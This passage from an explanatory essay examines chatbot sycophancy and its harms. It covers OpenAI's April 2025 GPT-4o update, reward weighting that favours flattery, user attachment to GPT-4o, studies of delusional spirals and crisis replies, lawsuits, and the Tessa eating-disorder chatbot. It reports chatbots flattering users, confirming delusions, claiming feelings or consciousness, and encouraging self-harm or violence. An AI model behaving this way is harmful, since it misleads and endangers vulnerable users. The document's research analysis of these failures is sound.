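Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users pressed Claude in the ways that had led it to give in. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written description of the character it wants Claude to have. To test the results, the researchers gave new models the first part of real conversations in which older models had flattered the user, and presented the older models' replies as the new models' own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic had changed other things between the two models, so it does not claim that the new training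 data caused the improvement.

Users' approval may work against making chatbots prosocial. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that was not their own, or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of false belief. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote personal messages for users to send, and a few users later regretted sending them, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

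In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up votes than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during preference training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, yet it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Because this result concerns the reward itself, it is stronger evidence than a pattern in logs alone. It shows that preference training could encourage such replies, but not how many of the risky conversations it caused.

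### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' votes probably changed a chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

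OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had been trying to improve the model's default personality and had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that, after fine-tuning a model, the company uses reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

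The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weight can be enough to do this. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' votes gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If votes count for 20% of the reward, the honest reply wins:

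0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, against 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If votes count for 30%, the flattering reply wins:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, against 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Training would then push the model towards flattery, although the main signal still prefers honesty.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem partly because none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its other automated tests had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, a kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win votes by flattering people would probably do well in such a trial.

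Preference training is the best-supported cause of the change, which reached the public because safeguards were missing. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed or how much more the model agreed with users. The attempt to improve the model's personality may also have contributed, since Ibrahim and colleagues later found that training a model to be warm can by itself make it more sycophantic. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

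### The retirement of GPT-4o

The rollback left in place an earlier version of GPT-4o that many people were fond of. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then only a tiny share of users still chose it, but some of them campaigned to keep it and described its removal as the loss of a friend or partner.

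There had been earlier signs of this attachment. In Phang and colleagues' November 2024 survey, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. According to The New York Times, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before that research. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people by Platformer's calculation, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

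Some users tried to protect a chatbot's personality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes one who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its character, then pasted the message into new conversations. Other people in the study feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot.

A company can withdraw a companion from everyone at once, and the product decision to remove GPT-4o distressed users. It is less clear why they had become so attached. The model's warmth is an obvious possible explanation, but so are its flattery, its memory of earlier conversations and habit, and nobody has compared versions that differed in only one of these.

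### Delusions and crises

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that their use of chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs that showed no delusions, so the study can't show how common such cases are. About half the participants discussed pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious.

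The researchers used a language model to look for 28 kinds of behaviour in the messages. Its labels matched those of the majority of human readers on 77.9% of a sample. By this count, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. However, the researchers counted summarising what the user had said, to show understanding, as a sign of sycophancy. Such summaries appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, but they are also a normal part of counselling, and ESConv's supporters used a similar strategy, restatement. More worryingly, the chatbots told users in 37.5% of their messages that the users or their ideas had grand significance.

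Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express romantic interest. In all but one of the logs, a chatbot claimed to have feelings or consciousness. The models may have learned to make such claims by imitating human supporters' self-disclosure, but the logs can't show where they learned them.

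In a crisis, the chatbots acknowledged feelings more often than they tried to protect people. After 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots acknowledged their pain 66.2% of the time, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged it 16.7% of the time. Moore and colleagues say in one place that the chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases, and in another that they did so in 17%. Even the lower figure is alarming, though it comes from a few people in extreme situations.

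Researchers can compare models more fairly with an audit than with logs, because they can send each model the same prepared messages. In a 2025 audit, some members of the same team found that chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking when they should have questioned it.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations among the things it needed to improve. It released a retrained GPT-5 in October and had clinicians compare it with GPT-4o on conversations chosen to be difficult.

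| Subject of the conversation | Replies rated | Reduction in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

The improvement seems to have come from targeted work rather than from the newer model alone. In an automated test on psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the August version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. In one sample conversation, a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The October version acknowledges the user's fear, then says plainly that no aircraft can do this. Clinicians working with OpenAI rated the model's replies and wrote ideal ones, but OpenAI does not say how much of the training used the ideal replies.

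OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and published the results, so an independent test would be more convincing. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and took part in delusional conversations, but they had too few conversations to compare it with GPT-4o.

Missing safeguards are the best-supported cause of chatbots' failures in crises, since targeted training reduced those failures. The growth of delusions over thousands of messages is harder to explain. Sycophancy learned through preference training probably contributed, but some participants might have become deluded even without a chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Neither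 figure measures how many of these people ChatGPT made better or worse.

### Lawsuits

Families and users in the United States have sued chatbot companies over alleged harms. A mother sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. The parents of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. Two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The allegations in those seven lawsuits had not been tested in court by early 2026.

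The plaintiffs mostly blame product design and missing safeguards. They may be right, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, and lawyers on both sides choose which messages to emphasise. Character.AI has announced that it will end open-ended roleplay for users under 18, but this doesn't establish whether the feature caused the harm.

### Tessa

An older case involved Tessa, a chatbot with no empathy training that psychologists had designed to help prevent eating disorders. It guided people through prepared exercises, and in a randomized trial it reduced women's concerns about their weight and shape. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered it to the public. In 2023 the charity announced that it would close its telephone helpline, and planned to direct people to Tessa among other resources.

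The psychologists had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, but callers to a helpline may already be seriously ill. In May 2023, users reported that it was giving weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for somebody with an eating disorder, and the charity took it offline. The company that ran the software had added a feature that generated answers to users' questions, so Tessa was no longer limited to the replies its designers had written.

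Product design is the best-supported cause. The software had changed since the trial, and the charity was about to rely on it for people with greater needs. Better safeguards might have caught the advice before users did. The public reports don't show how many people received the advice or whether anyone followed it.
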